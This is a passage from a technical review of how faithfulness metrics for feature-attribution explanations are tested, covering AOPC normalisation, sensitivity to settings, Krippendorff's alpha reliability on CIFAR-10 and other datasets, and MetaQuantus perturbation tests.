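Removing a few pixels at a time requires many runs of the model and can cause adversarial effects, where changes too small for people to notice alter the output. Large patches require fewer runs but give a coarse curve, as Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) note in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. Changing the patch size can reverse a ranking of methods because some locate single pixels well and others locate regions well.

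The effect of the replacement value also depends on segment size. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) divided images into segments and filled each one with its own average colour. This hid less from the classifier than a single solid colour did, and the difference grew as the segments got smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform. If a segment is a single pixel, its average is the pixel itself, so nothing is removed.

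Blücher and colleagues estimated how much each choice matters by covering random patches and tracking the model's score for the original class. The typical variation (interquartile range) in the average score was 0.188 for the replacement value, 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the patch shape. These figures suggest that the replacement value deserves the most attention, though they measure changes in the scores, not how often rankings flip.

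### Seeds

The training seed sets a network's initial weights. Two runs with different seeds can reach the same accuracy with different weights, which changes both the explanation and the score the metric gives it. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared text classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and agreed on the vast majority of predictions. The top 25% of words in their explanations sometimes overlapped no more than those of a trained and an untrained model.

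*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) measured the overlap between four such models as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either list. The overlap was 0.33 to 0.44 for ordinary models and 0.41 to 0.56 after training designed to make explanations more robust. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021), however, found that new initial weights had only a limited effect on the scores, and that the effect was larger for long sentences than short ones.

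Two models may rely on different words, so different attributions do not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. For metrics, the question is whether the ranking of methods stays the same under a new seed, and there is less evidence on that. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) tests its own metric, which removes one image patch at a time and uses models already trained on images with a missing patch. The scores hardly changed across five ResNet-50 models that differed in their fine-tuning seed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) accounts for differences between models by scoring attributions across a set of models with nearly equal accuracy.

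Explanation methods that sample, such as LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, have their own random seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) varied the model seed and the explainer seed separately, using five of each. Feature importance varied a lot across model seeds and much less across explainer seeds. That result depends on drawing enough samples, and would probably not hold for KernelSHAP runs with as few samples as those in Klein and colleagues' benchmark.

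Metrics that use random sampling add a third source of randomness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on internal features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting a network's activations into simpler components). The metric picks 20 features at random, changes each one, and correlates SHAP's importance scores with the effects of those changes. For a linear model, one draw gave a correlation of −0.083, which alone would suggest that SHAP's scores were almost unrelated to the effects, but ten draws gave a mean of 0.264 and a standard deviation of 0.184.

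### Datasets and the Meta-Rank benchmark

A setting that works on one dataset can fail on another. Replacing pixels with black removes information from a photograph but may change nothing where an image's background is already black. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) raise the same concern about satellite and aerial images, because researchers developed most of the metrics for ordinary photographs.

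*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta-Rank, the broadest test of consistency across settings. The benchmark covers eight explanation methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets (aerial scenes, food, places and ImageNet). Thirteen pairings of model and dataset, each scored under MoRF and LeRF, give 26 test cases. Duan and colleagues ranked the methods in each case and correlated the rankings for only the cases that allowed a clean comparison, counting a correlation above 0.8 as strong.

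| What changes between the two cases | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Model | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

Guided Backpropagation, for example, did very well with one network on ImageNet but was third worst with the same architecture on food images. The 0.8 threshold is demanding with only eight methods. Moving one method four places, while the others keep their relative order, lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.76. Rankings that mostly agree can therefore still count as "not strong", though Duan and colleagues also found many correlations below 0.6.

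Rankings were much steadier within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 on aerial scenes, the ranking after 200 passes through the training data differed only slightly from the rankings after 100 and 150. Comparing points in one run is a weaker test than training again with a new seed, because the weights at those points are related.

Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD on four test cases, and no pair of cases reached an agreement of 0.8. This does not contradict Rong and colleagues, who set out to reconcile two removal orders, MoRF and LeRF, and whose best figure for agreement between them was 0.61. ROAD did not reconcile scores across different models and datasets.

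Meta-Rank combines all 26 rankings. For each pair of methods, it takes the share of cases in which one beats the other, converts that share to log odds, and finds scores whose differences match the log odds. Gradient × Input came first (2.32), followed by Integrated Gradients (2.07) and DeepLIFT (1.08). On a linear model with zero as the neutral input, all three reduce to weight times input, which is the attribution that scores best when masked features are replaced with zero. If Duan and colleagues masked pixels with zeros, as is common, the leaderboard may partly reflect that choice, and averaging over models and datasets would not remove the bias because every test case would share it.

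### Why raw AOPC scores mislead across models

Some researchers use AOPC to claim that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies in leading venues that compare AOPC across models. They argue that such comparisons can be wrong because each model has its own lowest and highest possible AOPC.

They illustrate this with two linear models of four features, each equal to 1:

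$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1, and their weights are the correct attributions. Removing features from $f_1$ in the correct order, $x_4, x_2, x_1, x_3$, gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.9. Both explanations are correct, but $f_2$ scores higher because it depends mostly on one feature.

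Edin and colleagues' solution is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The rescaling matters most when one explanation is wrong. Suppose an explanation of $f_2$ ranks $x_4$ above $x_3$, although $x_3$ has more than three times the weight. The explanation's drops are 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1.

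| Explanation | Raw AOPC (MoRF) | Possible range | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, correct order | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 1 |
| $f_2$, correct order | 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 1 |
| $f_2$, $x_4$ wrongly first | 0.775 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |

The wrong explanation of $f_2$ gets a better raw score than the perfect explanation of $f_1$. Interactions between features can widen this gap. Edin and colleagues give a model built from "or" conditions whose best possible score is 0.6, and one built from "and" conditions whose worst possible score is 0.65.

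The same thing happens with trained language models. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit of the score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Across five text datasets, Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs keep their order. The correlation ranged from 0.25 to 1 for rankings of models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for rankings of explanation methods within a model. Normalising only shifts and stretches the scale for each input, so it cannot reorder the methods on a single input, but it can slightly reorder their averages because each input gets its own scale.

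They recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their training seed. Finding the exact limits takes a lot of computation because it means trying every removal order. A search that keeps only the most promising partial orders took about ten minutes per 512-token text, and one dataset needed a search 200 times as wide as the others. Normalisation doesn't change the other settings, so a poor replacement value will still produce a poor score.

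### Choosing settings to get a result

These effects let an author choose settings that give a preferred result. Wickstrøm and colleagues show this by searching for the combination of settings that most favoured one explanation method over its rivals. They searched 18 combinations, using only values that are common in published work: three patch sizes, three replacements (blurring and two kinds of noise), and attributions with or without normalisation.

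Changing a single setting is sometimes enough to reorder the methods. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, LRP was the worst of three methods when removed pixels were replaced with uniform noise and the best when they were blurred. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, each of the three methods ranked best under at least one setting. The table shows areas under the removal curve, where lower is better and only scores in the same row are comparable.

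| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

KernelSHAP beats the plain gradient by only a small margin, and searching for favourable settings does not always work. On ImageNet, the plain gradient came first whichever method the search tried to favour. An honest author can also end up with a favourable result, for example by copying settings from an earlier paper that happen to suit the new method. *VARSHAP* (2025) uses 100 random sets of six features, with black or uniform replacements, for faithfulness correlation, but nothing about the metric makes six a better choice than five or ten.

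Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every plausible combination of settings and averaging the ranks into a Mean Resilience Rank. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14) across four datasets, KernelSHAP 0.31 (0.31) and the plain gradient 0.41 (0.30). The procedure therefore did not produce a clear winner, which is arguably the correct outcome when the ranking depends so heavily on the settings. It also takes a lot of computation, and an author still has to decide which settings are plausible. MetaQuantus, a tool for testing metrics, can also help choose settings by checking how a metric responds under each one to controlled changes in the input and the model.

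Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper report at least one faithfulness metric, at least one stability metric, and a check that the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised. An author can still satisfy this by reporting only the faithfulness metric that gives the best result.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators should justify each choice by what the explanation is for, rather than look for a neutral setting. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons given in credit refusal notices. The procedure ranks candidate lists of a fixed length by their average Shapley contribution. The disclosure rules and the purpose of the notices support some of the procedure's choices but leave others open.

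## Testing metrics with reliability statistics from psychology

Even with the same replacement value, removal order and dataset, a metric can rank explanation methods differently from one image to the next. Averages over thousands of images hide this inconsistency. Tomsett and colleagues looked for it with statistics that psychologists use to check their own tests. Psychologists have a similar problem because they can't look up a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with a questionnaire score. They can still check whether the questionnaire is reliable, though reliability doesn't make it valid.

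### Images as raters

In a psychological assessment, several raters may give the same set of tests to one person. Tomsett and colleagues treat the neural network as the person, the explanation methods as the tests, and each image as a rater. The faithfulness metric scores every method on every image, so each image produces a ranking of the methods. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, but it helps match each kind of consistency with a suitable statistic.

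| Type of reliability | What it means for a faithfulness metric | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | One metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Inter-method | Under one metric, the scores of different explanation methods rise and fall together from image to image | Spearman's $\rho$ |
| Internal consistency | Different metrics give similar scores to the same method's explanations | Spearman's $\rho$ |

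Suppose AOPC scores SHAP's explanation of a frog photograph higher than its explanation of a truck photograph. Inter-method reliability is high if AOPC also scores other methods' explanations higher on the frog than on the truck. Internal consistency is high if a different metric, such as faithfulness correlation, also scores SHAP higher on the frog. Inter-rater reliability concerns the ranking of methods rather than photographs. It is high if AOPC scores SHAP above, say, Gradient × Input on both photographs.

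Psychologists usually also measure test-retest reliability, meaning whether a person who takes the same test twice gets a similar score. Tomsett and colleagues left it out because their explanation methods and their network were deterministic, so a second run would produce the same explanations. That reasoning doesn't apply to explanation methods and metrics that sample at random. It also doesn't fully cover their own experiment, because one of the two replacement values was a random colour.

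Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, later ran what was in effect a test-retest check. They computed sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images, using random sets of pixels. On large images, its scores varied much more between repeats, relative to how much they varied between images, than those of a new version that removes whole image segments. This is probably because 100 random sets are a much smaller share of the possible sets of pixels than of the possible sets of segments.

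### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed his alpha to measure how well people agree when they classify texts. It compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ measures how much the raters actually disagree, and $D_e$ how much they would disagree if chance alone decided their ratings. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for random rankings, and negative if the raters disagree more than expected by chance.

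For three images that each give a ranking of methods A, B and C, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two images' ranks for the same method, taken over all nine combinations of image pair and method. $D_e$ is the average squared difference over all 36 possible pairs of the nine pooled ranks (three 1s, three 2s and three 3s). Nine of those pairs are identical, 18 differ by one rank and nine differ by two, so $D_e = (18 \times 1 + 9 \times 4)/36 = 1.5$. The general formula for ranked data in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the same alpha when every image's ranking includes every method and has no ties.

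| Rankings by the three images | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, ABC, ABC | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| ABC, ABC, BAC | 0.44 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| ABC, ABC, CBA | 1.78 | 1.5 | −0.19 |

In the middle row, the third image swaps its top two methods. The ranks of A and B each differ by one in two of the three image pairs, so four of the nine squared differences are 1. In the bottom row, the third image reverses the whole order. The ranks of A and C each differ by two in two image pairs, so four of the nine squared differences are 4. Alpha falls below zero because two of the three image pairs have opposite rankings, even though the remaining pair has identical rankings.

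Alpha is closely related to the rank correlation used earlier for comparing metrics. For $N$ images that each rank $M$ methods without ties,

$$\alpha = \bar\rho + \frac{1 - \bar\rho}{NM}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of two images. The last term matters with three images and vanishes with thousands. In a large study, alpha is simply how well one image's ranking of the methods matches another's, on average.

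No strict cut-off exists, but Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Social scientists who use alpha commonly want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, reaching 86% test accuracy. They explained its output on all 10,000 test images with four methods: the plain gradient (its largest absolute value over the three colour channels), Gradient × Input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the layers and assigns only positive relevance. As a control, they added an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network, so it cannot faithfully explain what the network does.

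They scored the explanations with AOPC, under both MoRF and LeRF, and with faithfulness correlation computed one pixel at a time. For AOPC, they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one by one. Changing every pixel of every image for faithfulness correlation would have taken too long, so they picked 100 pixel positions at random and used the same ones throughout. They ran each metric with two replacement values, the dataset's mean colour and random colours. The table shows some of the alphas.

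| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC (MoRF), 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC (MoRF), 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC (LeRF), 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
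| AOPC (LeRF), 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65. With five methods, two images' rankings have a correlation of about 0.5 if the second image swaps first place with third and fourth with fifth. The confidence intervals extend only about 0.02 either side of each value, so a larger sample would not have raised any alpha to 0.65.

Even an alpha of 0.48 overstates the metric's reliability, because it includes the edge detector. MoRF consistently ranked the edge detector low across images, and a method whose rank rarely changes raises alpha. Without the edge detector, alpha is 0.37. Alphas are therefore hard to compare between studies that test different sets of methods, and an author could raise alpha by adding an obviously bad method.

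Random colours more than halved the alphas for MoRF. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness caused the drop, but this can't be the full explanation, because random colours raised the alphas for LeRF.

Inter-method reliability was higher for AOPC (MoRF), with an average correlation between methods of 0.47 to 0.67 without the edge detector, than for faithfulness correlation, where it was 0.13 to 0.18. AOPC's higher reliability may come from the images rather than the quality of the explanations. If the network's score for an image drops sharply as soon as a few pixels change, every method will get a high AOPC on that image, even if its explanation is poor. Edin and colleagues later showed how much the possible range of AOPC differs between inputs, and that alone could make the methods' scores rise and fall together.

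Internal consistency was low. The correlation between faithfulness correlation and AOPC (MoRF) ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient. Two versions of AOPC (MoRF) that removed the same pixels in the same order but used different replacement values correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

A low AOPC is good under LeRF but bad under MoRF, so if the paper correlated the raw values, as its definitions suggest, a positive correlation between MoRF and LeRF means that the two orders disagree. They correlated at 0.77 for SHAP, so SHAP tended to do well under MoRF on the same images where it did badly under LeRF. By the same logic, the correlations of −0.09 to −0.22 between faithfulness correlation and AOPC (LeRF) indicate weak agreement, though the paper lists them as a sign of inconsistency.

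### Why the edge detector won under LeRF

MoRF and LeRF also ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders on average. Under MoRF, Gradient × Input came first with the mean colour as the replacement value, and SHAP came first with random colours. Under LeRF, with either replacement value, the best scores went to deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, the only method whose output contains no information about the network. SHAP came third and Gradient × Input came last.

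Tomsett and colleagues found two causes. The first is that LeRF gives high scores to explanations that look like edge maps. An edge map gives its lowest values to large areas of uniform colour, such as a clear sky, so LeRF removes these areas first. Replacing sky with the mean colour destroys little that the network needs, so the network's score stays high. The second cause is that the mean colour removes edges poorly. If every pixel along an outline changes to the same colour, the outline remains, with a different contrast. Deep Taylor decomposition, which concentrates on edges, therefore did badly under MoRF with the mean colour. Both it and the edge detector did better under MoRF with random colours, which break up the outline.

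The other cause concerns negative attributions, which SHAP and Gradient × Input use to mark pixels that count against the predicted class. LeRF removes the most negative pixels first, and under this order both methods did worse than a random ordering. But the network gave 59% of the test images a confidence above 0.99, and a score that high has almost no room to rise when pixels that count against the class are removed. When Tomsett and colleagues looked only at the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random.

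Both causes are part of the test setup. The edge detector won because the test fills in flat areas with a flat colour, and SHAP and Gradient × Input scored poorly on LeRF partly because the network was overconfident. Tomsett and colleagues advise metric designers to look for ways to trick their own metrics, and give the edge detector as an example.

### What a low alpha can mean

The experiment used one network, one dataset and four explanation methods. Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable and recommend that users run the same checks on their own model and data.

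A harder problem is that a low alpha may reflect real differences between images rather than a flaw in the metric. When several raters assess the same person, disagreement between them is error. But two images are different inputs, and the network may process them differently, so SHAP may really be the best method for one and the worst for another. A perfect metric would then rank the methods differently on the two images, and its alpha would be low. The data give some reason to take this seriously, because scores depended on what the image showed. Frogs, for example, generally got better scores than other classes on MoRF and faithfulness correlation, and worse scores on LeRF.

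Near-ties between methods also push alpha towards zero, however good the metric is. Alpha cannot distinguish these cases from noise in the metric. Telling them apart requires changes whose effects researchers know in advance. MetaQuantus, from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), tests metrics with such changes.

How much a low alpha matters depends on the use. With 10,000 images, the average scores in this experiment had very narrow confidence intervals, so a developer choosing one default method for a model can still rank methods by their averages with some confidence, for that metric and those settings. The average gives little help to an auditor checking whether the explanation of one credit refusal is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues argue that researchers report average results, while people who make decisions from individual outputs often need results for individual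 explanations.

### The same tests on other images and models

Gevaert and colleagues extended the experiment to 14 explanation methods and eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Alpha was fairly low for most metrics. It was generally highest on the two datasets of tiny greyscale images, but no metric was the most consistent on every dataset. Correlations between metrics were also mostly low.

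They did find strong correlations between versions of one metric with different replacement values. On ImageNet, for example, Deletion scores with the mean colour and with random values correlated at 0.85 under MoRF. This is compatible with the reversals that Picard and colleagues found, because Gevaert and colleagues, like Tomsett and colleagues, took one explanation method at a time and correlated its scores across images. Two metrics can give SHAP high scores on the same images and still rank SHAP and Integrated Gradients in opposite orders. Saifullah and colleagues correlated the rankings of the methods instead, which is closer to what someone choosing a method needs.

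MoRF and LeRF versions of the same metric had strong negative correlations, and Gevaert and colleagues conclude that one of the two is largely redundant. The paper defines low scores as good under MoRF and high scores as good under LeRF, so a negative correlation would mean that the two versions agree, contrary to the CIFAR-10 result. If the scores were adjusted before the correlation so that higher was always better, a negative correlation would mean that the versions conflict, and dropping one would hide the conflict.

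To choose metrics, they advise running a pilot study, keeping the metrics with high alphas, and among those preferring metrics that correlate weakly with each other. In their demonstration on ImageNet, they used 64 images and discarded metrics with an alpha below 0.3, less than half the usual threshold. They treat low correlation between metrics as useful variety, while Tomsett and colleagues treat it as a warning that the metrics may not measure the same thing.

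To compare two methods, Gevaert and colleagues report the share of images on which one beats the other, which is easier to interpret than alpha. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs much less computation, on 60% to 80% of images under most metrics. On MNIST, DeepLIFT won on most images under almost every metric.

The model also affects alpha. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, kept the metrics the same and changed how they trained a ResNet-50 network. They suspected that altered images unlike those in the training data make the rankings erratic, so they added images with blacked-out or blurred patches to that data. They also tried adding adversarial images and using a training loss that discourages overconfidence. They compared alphas for 12 explanation methods and eight metrics on five datasets, including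 photographs of birds and cars and microscope images of embryos.

All three changes together raised alpha by 0.083 on average. Altered images plus the new loss raised it by 0.067, and adversarial images alone lowered it slightly. The effects differed greatly between metrics. On the car photographs, altered images plus the new loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for the metric that dims everything the explanation marks as important, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for the metric that dims everything else.

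In Gomez and Mouchère's experiments on bird photographs, one metric ranked RISE first among four methods on about 60% of images after ordinary training and on more than 80% after the modified training. RISE was the top method in both cases, but a researcher would need fewer images to identify it after the modified training.

These results support the suspicion that part of the inconsistency comes from how networks react to unfamiliar images. But someone who retrains a network already in use in order to explain it would be explaining a different network. On the bird photographs, the three changes together also cut accuracy from 76.6% to 70.0%.

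### High alphas on image mosaics

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied the inter-rater and inter-method tests to metrics that don't remove any part of the image. They arranged two photographs from a target class and two from other classes in a two-by-two mosaic, then used each explanation method to explain the network's score for the target class. If the network can distinguish the classes, a good explanation should put its positive attributions on the two target photographs. The precision metric is the share of all positive attribution that falls there.

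For methods that also produce negative attributions, Fresz and colleagues defined further metrics by analogy with the scores used for classifiers. Sensitivity, for example, measures how much of the attribution on the target photographs is positive. They tested a ResNet-50 and a smaller network, VGG11, on three sets of mosaics: 200 of cars and cats, 200 of two similar breeds of mountain dog, and 10,000 that covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

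| Mosaics | Precision, ResNet-50 (8 methods) | Precision, VGG11 (8 methods) | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 (4 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and cats | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Two dog breeds | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

Several of these alphas pass the 0.65 threshold, which no metric in the CIFAR-10 experiment reached. For precision, alpha is highest where the classes are easiest to tell apart. This makes sense because, if the network uses the same features for both breeds, attribution will fall on all four photographs and give the metric little information.

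Sensitivity behaves differently, and its alpha of 0.98 on the dog breeds is suspicious. Fresz and colleagues expected explanations of these mosaics to be near random, yet the ranking of methods hardly changes from one mosaic to the next. This is probably because some methods rarely produce negative values. B-cos, which uses specially designed networks that supply their own explanations, produces almost none, and Fresz and colleagues found the imbalance between positive and negative values to be worst when the classes are hard to distinguish. A method with no negative values gets a perfect sensitivity on every mosaic, wherever it puts the positive ones. The near-perfect alpha then mostly reflects the sign of the values each method tends to produce, rather than whether it found the right photographs.

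For precision, inter-method reliability showed the opposite pattern to the alphas. On cars and cats, the precision scores of different methods were mostly unrelated across mosaics, and the highest correlation was 0.54. On the dog breeds, some pairs of methods had correlations close to 1. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the methods succeed on different images but some of them fail on the same ones. A metric can therefore score well on one statistic and poorly on the other, and a low inter-method correlation is not obviously a defect if explanation methods have different strengths.

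The mosaic metrics did not agree with each other either. Compared by eye, their rankings of the methods usually differed, and no method did well on all of the metrics. The ranking by precision also depended on the network. LIME had the best average precision for ResNet-50 but only the fifth best for VGG11.

Fresz and colleagues themselves point out that precision has a loophole too. An explanation that marks a single pixel in one of the target photographs gets a perfect score. A method that did this on every mosaic would always rank first, and including it in the comparison would raise alpha.

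## Testing metrics by perturbing the input and the model

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, by Anna Hedström and five colleagues, introduced MetaQuantus, which is meant to avoid the ambiguity of a low alpha by changing the input or the model in ways that should have predictable effects on a metric's scores. Like alpha, it tests a metric's reliability, not its validity.

MetaQuantus makes two kinds of change to the input or the model. A slight change leaves the predicted class the same, so a metric's scores should barely move, a property Hedström and colleagues call noise resilience. A disruptive change alters the predicted class, so the scores should clearly change too. They call this adversary reactivity, although the disruption is random noise and involves no attacker.

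### The two perturbation tests

The input perturbation test adds an independent random number to every pixel. The numbers lie between −0.001 and 0.001 for slight noise and between 0 and 1 for disruptive noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, slight noise changes a pixel by at most about a quarter of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image file.

The model perturbation test multiplies each weight in the network by a separate random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. The distribution's spread is 0.001 for slight noise and 2.0 for disruptive noise. At 2.0, about 24% of the weights change sign if the figure is a variance, or about 31% if it is a standard deviation. Hedström and colleagues offer all these noise levels as examples to adjust to the data and the model.

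After each change, MetaQuantus reruns the explanation method on the altered image or network, still explaining the class the model originally predicted, and scores the new explanation. In the main experiments, it did this five times per image and repeated the whole procedure three times.

### Three scores

The first score, intra-consistency, compares a metric's scores before and after the change:

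$$\text{IAC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\hat{q}, q'_k)$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the list of original scores for all the test images, $q'_k$ is the list after the $k$-th perturbation, and $K$ is the number of perturbations. The function $d$ returns the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in score across images by size and checks whether the increases and decreases balance. A p-value near 0 means the scores moved systematically in one direction. The p-value should therefore be high for slight noise and low for disruptive noise. MetaQuantus subtracts the p-value for disruptive noise from 1, so that higher is better in both cases.

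The second score, inter-consistency, is the average of a quantity $U_{i,j}$ over every image $i$ and every explanation method $j$. To compute $U_{i,j}$, MetaQuantus first averages the scores over the $K$ perturbations. Under slight noise, $U_{i,j}$ is 1 if method $j$ keeps exactly the same rank on image $i$, and 0 otherwise. Under disruptive noise, it is 1 if the method's score gets worse, and 0 otherwise.

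Suppose a metric gives three methods the scores 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 on one image, and higher is better.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C | Inter-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score (rank) | 0.76 (2) | 0.86 (1) | 0.66 (3) | |
| After slight noise (rank) | 0.80 (1) | 0.78 (2) | 0.65 (3) | 1/3, since only C keeps its rank |
| After disruptive noise | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 2/3, since A and C get worse |

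When three methods are ranked on one image, the share that keep their rank under slight noise can only be 0, 1/3 or 1, because if two keep their ranks, the third must too. Swapping two nearly tied neighbours gives 1/3, and so does reversing the whole order, since the middle method stays in place. The score therefore doesn't measure how far the ranking moved.

The combined score, meta-consistency, is the mean of the four results (two for each kind of noise). Hedström and colleagues then average it over the input test and the model test.

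### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet tests covered ten metrics, using 206 images and a ResNet-18. The explanation methods were the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. Only two of the metrics measure faithfulness, and the rest measure other properties of an explanation.

| Category | What earns an explanation a good score | Combined scores of the two metrics |
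|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It matches what the model does | Pixel-flipping 0.698, faithfulness correlation 0.480 |
| Randomisation | It changes when the weights or the explained class change | Model parameter randomisation 0.697, random logit 0.604 |
| Complexity | It concentrates on few features | Sparseness 0.636, complexity 0.562 |
| Robustness | It stays similar when the input changes slightly | Local Lipschitz estimate 0.615, max-sensitivity 0.610 |
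| Localisation | It falls inside the marked object | Relevance mass accuracy 0.580, pointing game 0.537 |

Pixel-flipping, scored by the area under the removal curve, kept each method's rank under slight noise about 70% of the time. Faithfulness correlation did so 34.2% of the time on the input test and 32.9% on the model test, close to the one third expected from ranking three methods at random.

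The noise in the image is too faint to see, so it can hardly be responsible for such a result. Faithfulness correlation picks random sets of pixels, and in this experiment it also filled them with random values, so it would probably have ranked the methods differently on a second run even without added noise. For this metric, the slight-noise test is in effect a test-retest check, which Tomsett and colleagues did not run.

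Hedström and colleagues also ran the ten metrics on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and a version of MNIST with digits pasted onto photographs. Across all four datasets, robustness and randomisation metrics averaged about 0.65, and the other three categories averaged between 0.56 and 0.59. Hedström and colleagues suggest that these two categories did well because their metrics already include random noise. Profiles for localisation and complexity metrics, the only categories compared across architectures, also looked similar on a ResNet-18 and two transformers.

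Localisation metrics reacted weakly to disruption. The pointing game gives 1 if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object, and 0 otherwise. On ImageNet, its scores got worse after disruption in only 20% of cases on the input test and 3% on the model test. Hedström and colleagues blame the size of the boxes, since even scattered attributions often land inside a large box. The metric reacted much more strongly on the input test when the images were digits pasted onto photographs, where the box covers a quarter of the image.

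Box size can't be the whole explanation, because the pointing game reacted in only 0.1% of cases on the model test even with those smaller boxes. The scoring rule also contributes, since an image that scores 0 before the disruption cannot score lower afterwards, and MetaQuantus counts a tie as a failure to react.

### What a perfect metric could score

The combined score ranges from 0 to 1 in theory, but a good metric can't get close to 1. Under slight noise, a reliable metric's scores should be equally likely to rise or fall. The p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so a metric with perfect scores on everything else would reach about 0.875. On ImageNet, 15 of the 20 intra-consistency values for slight noise lie between 0.45 and 0.59.

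A metric can exceed 0.5 on this component if its scores do not change at all, since the p-value is then 1. It can also fall far below 0.5 because of a tiny change. If slight noise raised every score by 0.0001, the p-value over 200 images would be practically zero, because the test depends on how consistently the scores move in one direction, not on how far they move. Something like this may have happened to the complexity metric, which measures how evenly an attribution spreads over the image. On the MNIST input test, slight noise did not change its ranking of the methods on any image, yet its intra-consistency was 0.009. The noise probably spreads a little attribution over the black background, which raises the score almost every time.

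The disruptive half has a deeper problem, because MetaQuantus generates a new explanation for the disrupted model and nothing guarantees that it is less faithful than the old one. For a linear model with zero as the replacement value, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion are all exactly right, even after noise has changed the weights. A perfect faithfulness metric would give all three the highest score before and after. MetaQuantus would count this correct behaviour as a complete failure to react to the disruption, and the combined score would be 0.5.

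Hedström and colleagues expect scores to fall because they assume that an explanation of the undisturbed model is already about as good as the method can produce. They acknowledge that this may not hold and do not expect values near 1. In some results the scores improved instead. On the ImageNet model test, max-sensitivity received the maximum of 1.000 for changing its scores after disruption, but the scores got worse in only 2% of cases. Explanations of the scrambled network were mostly more stable than those of the working one.

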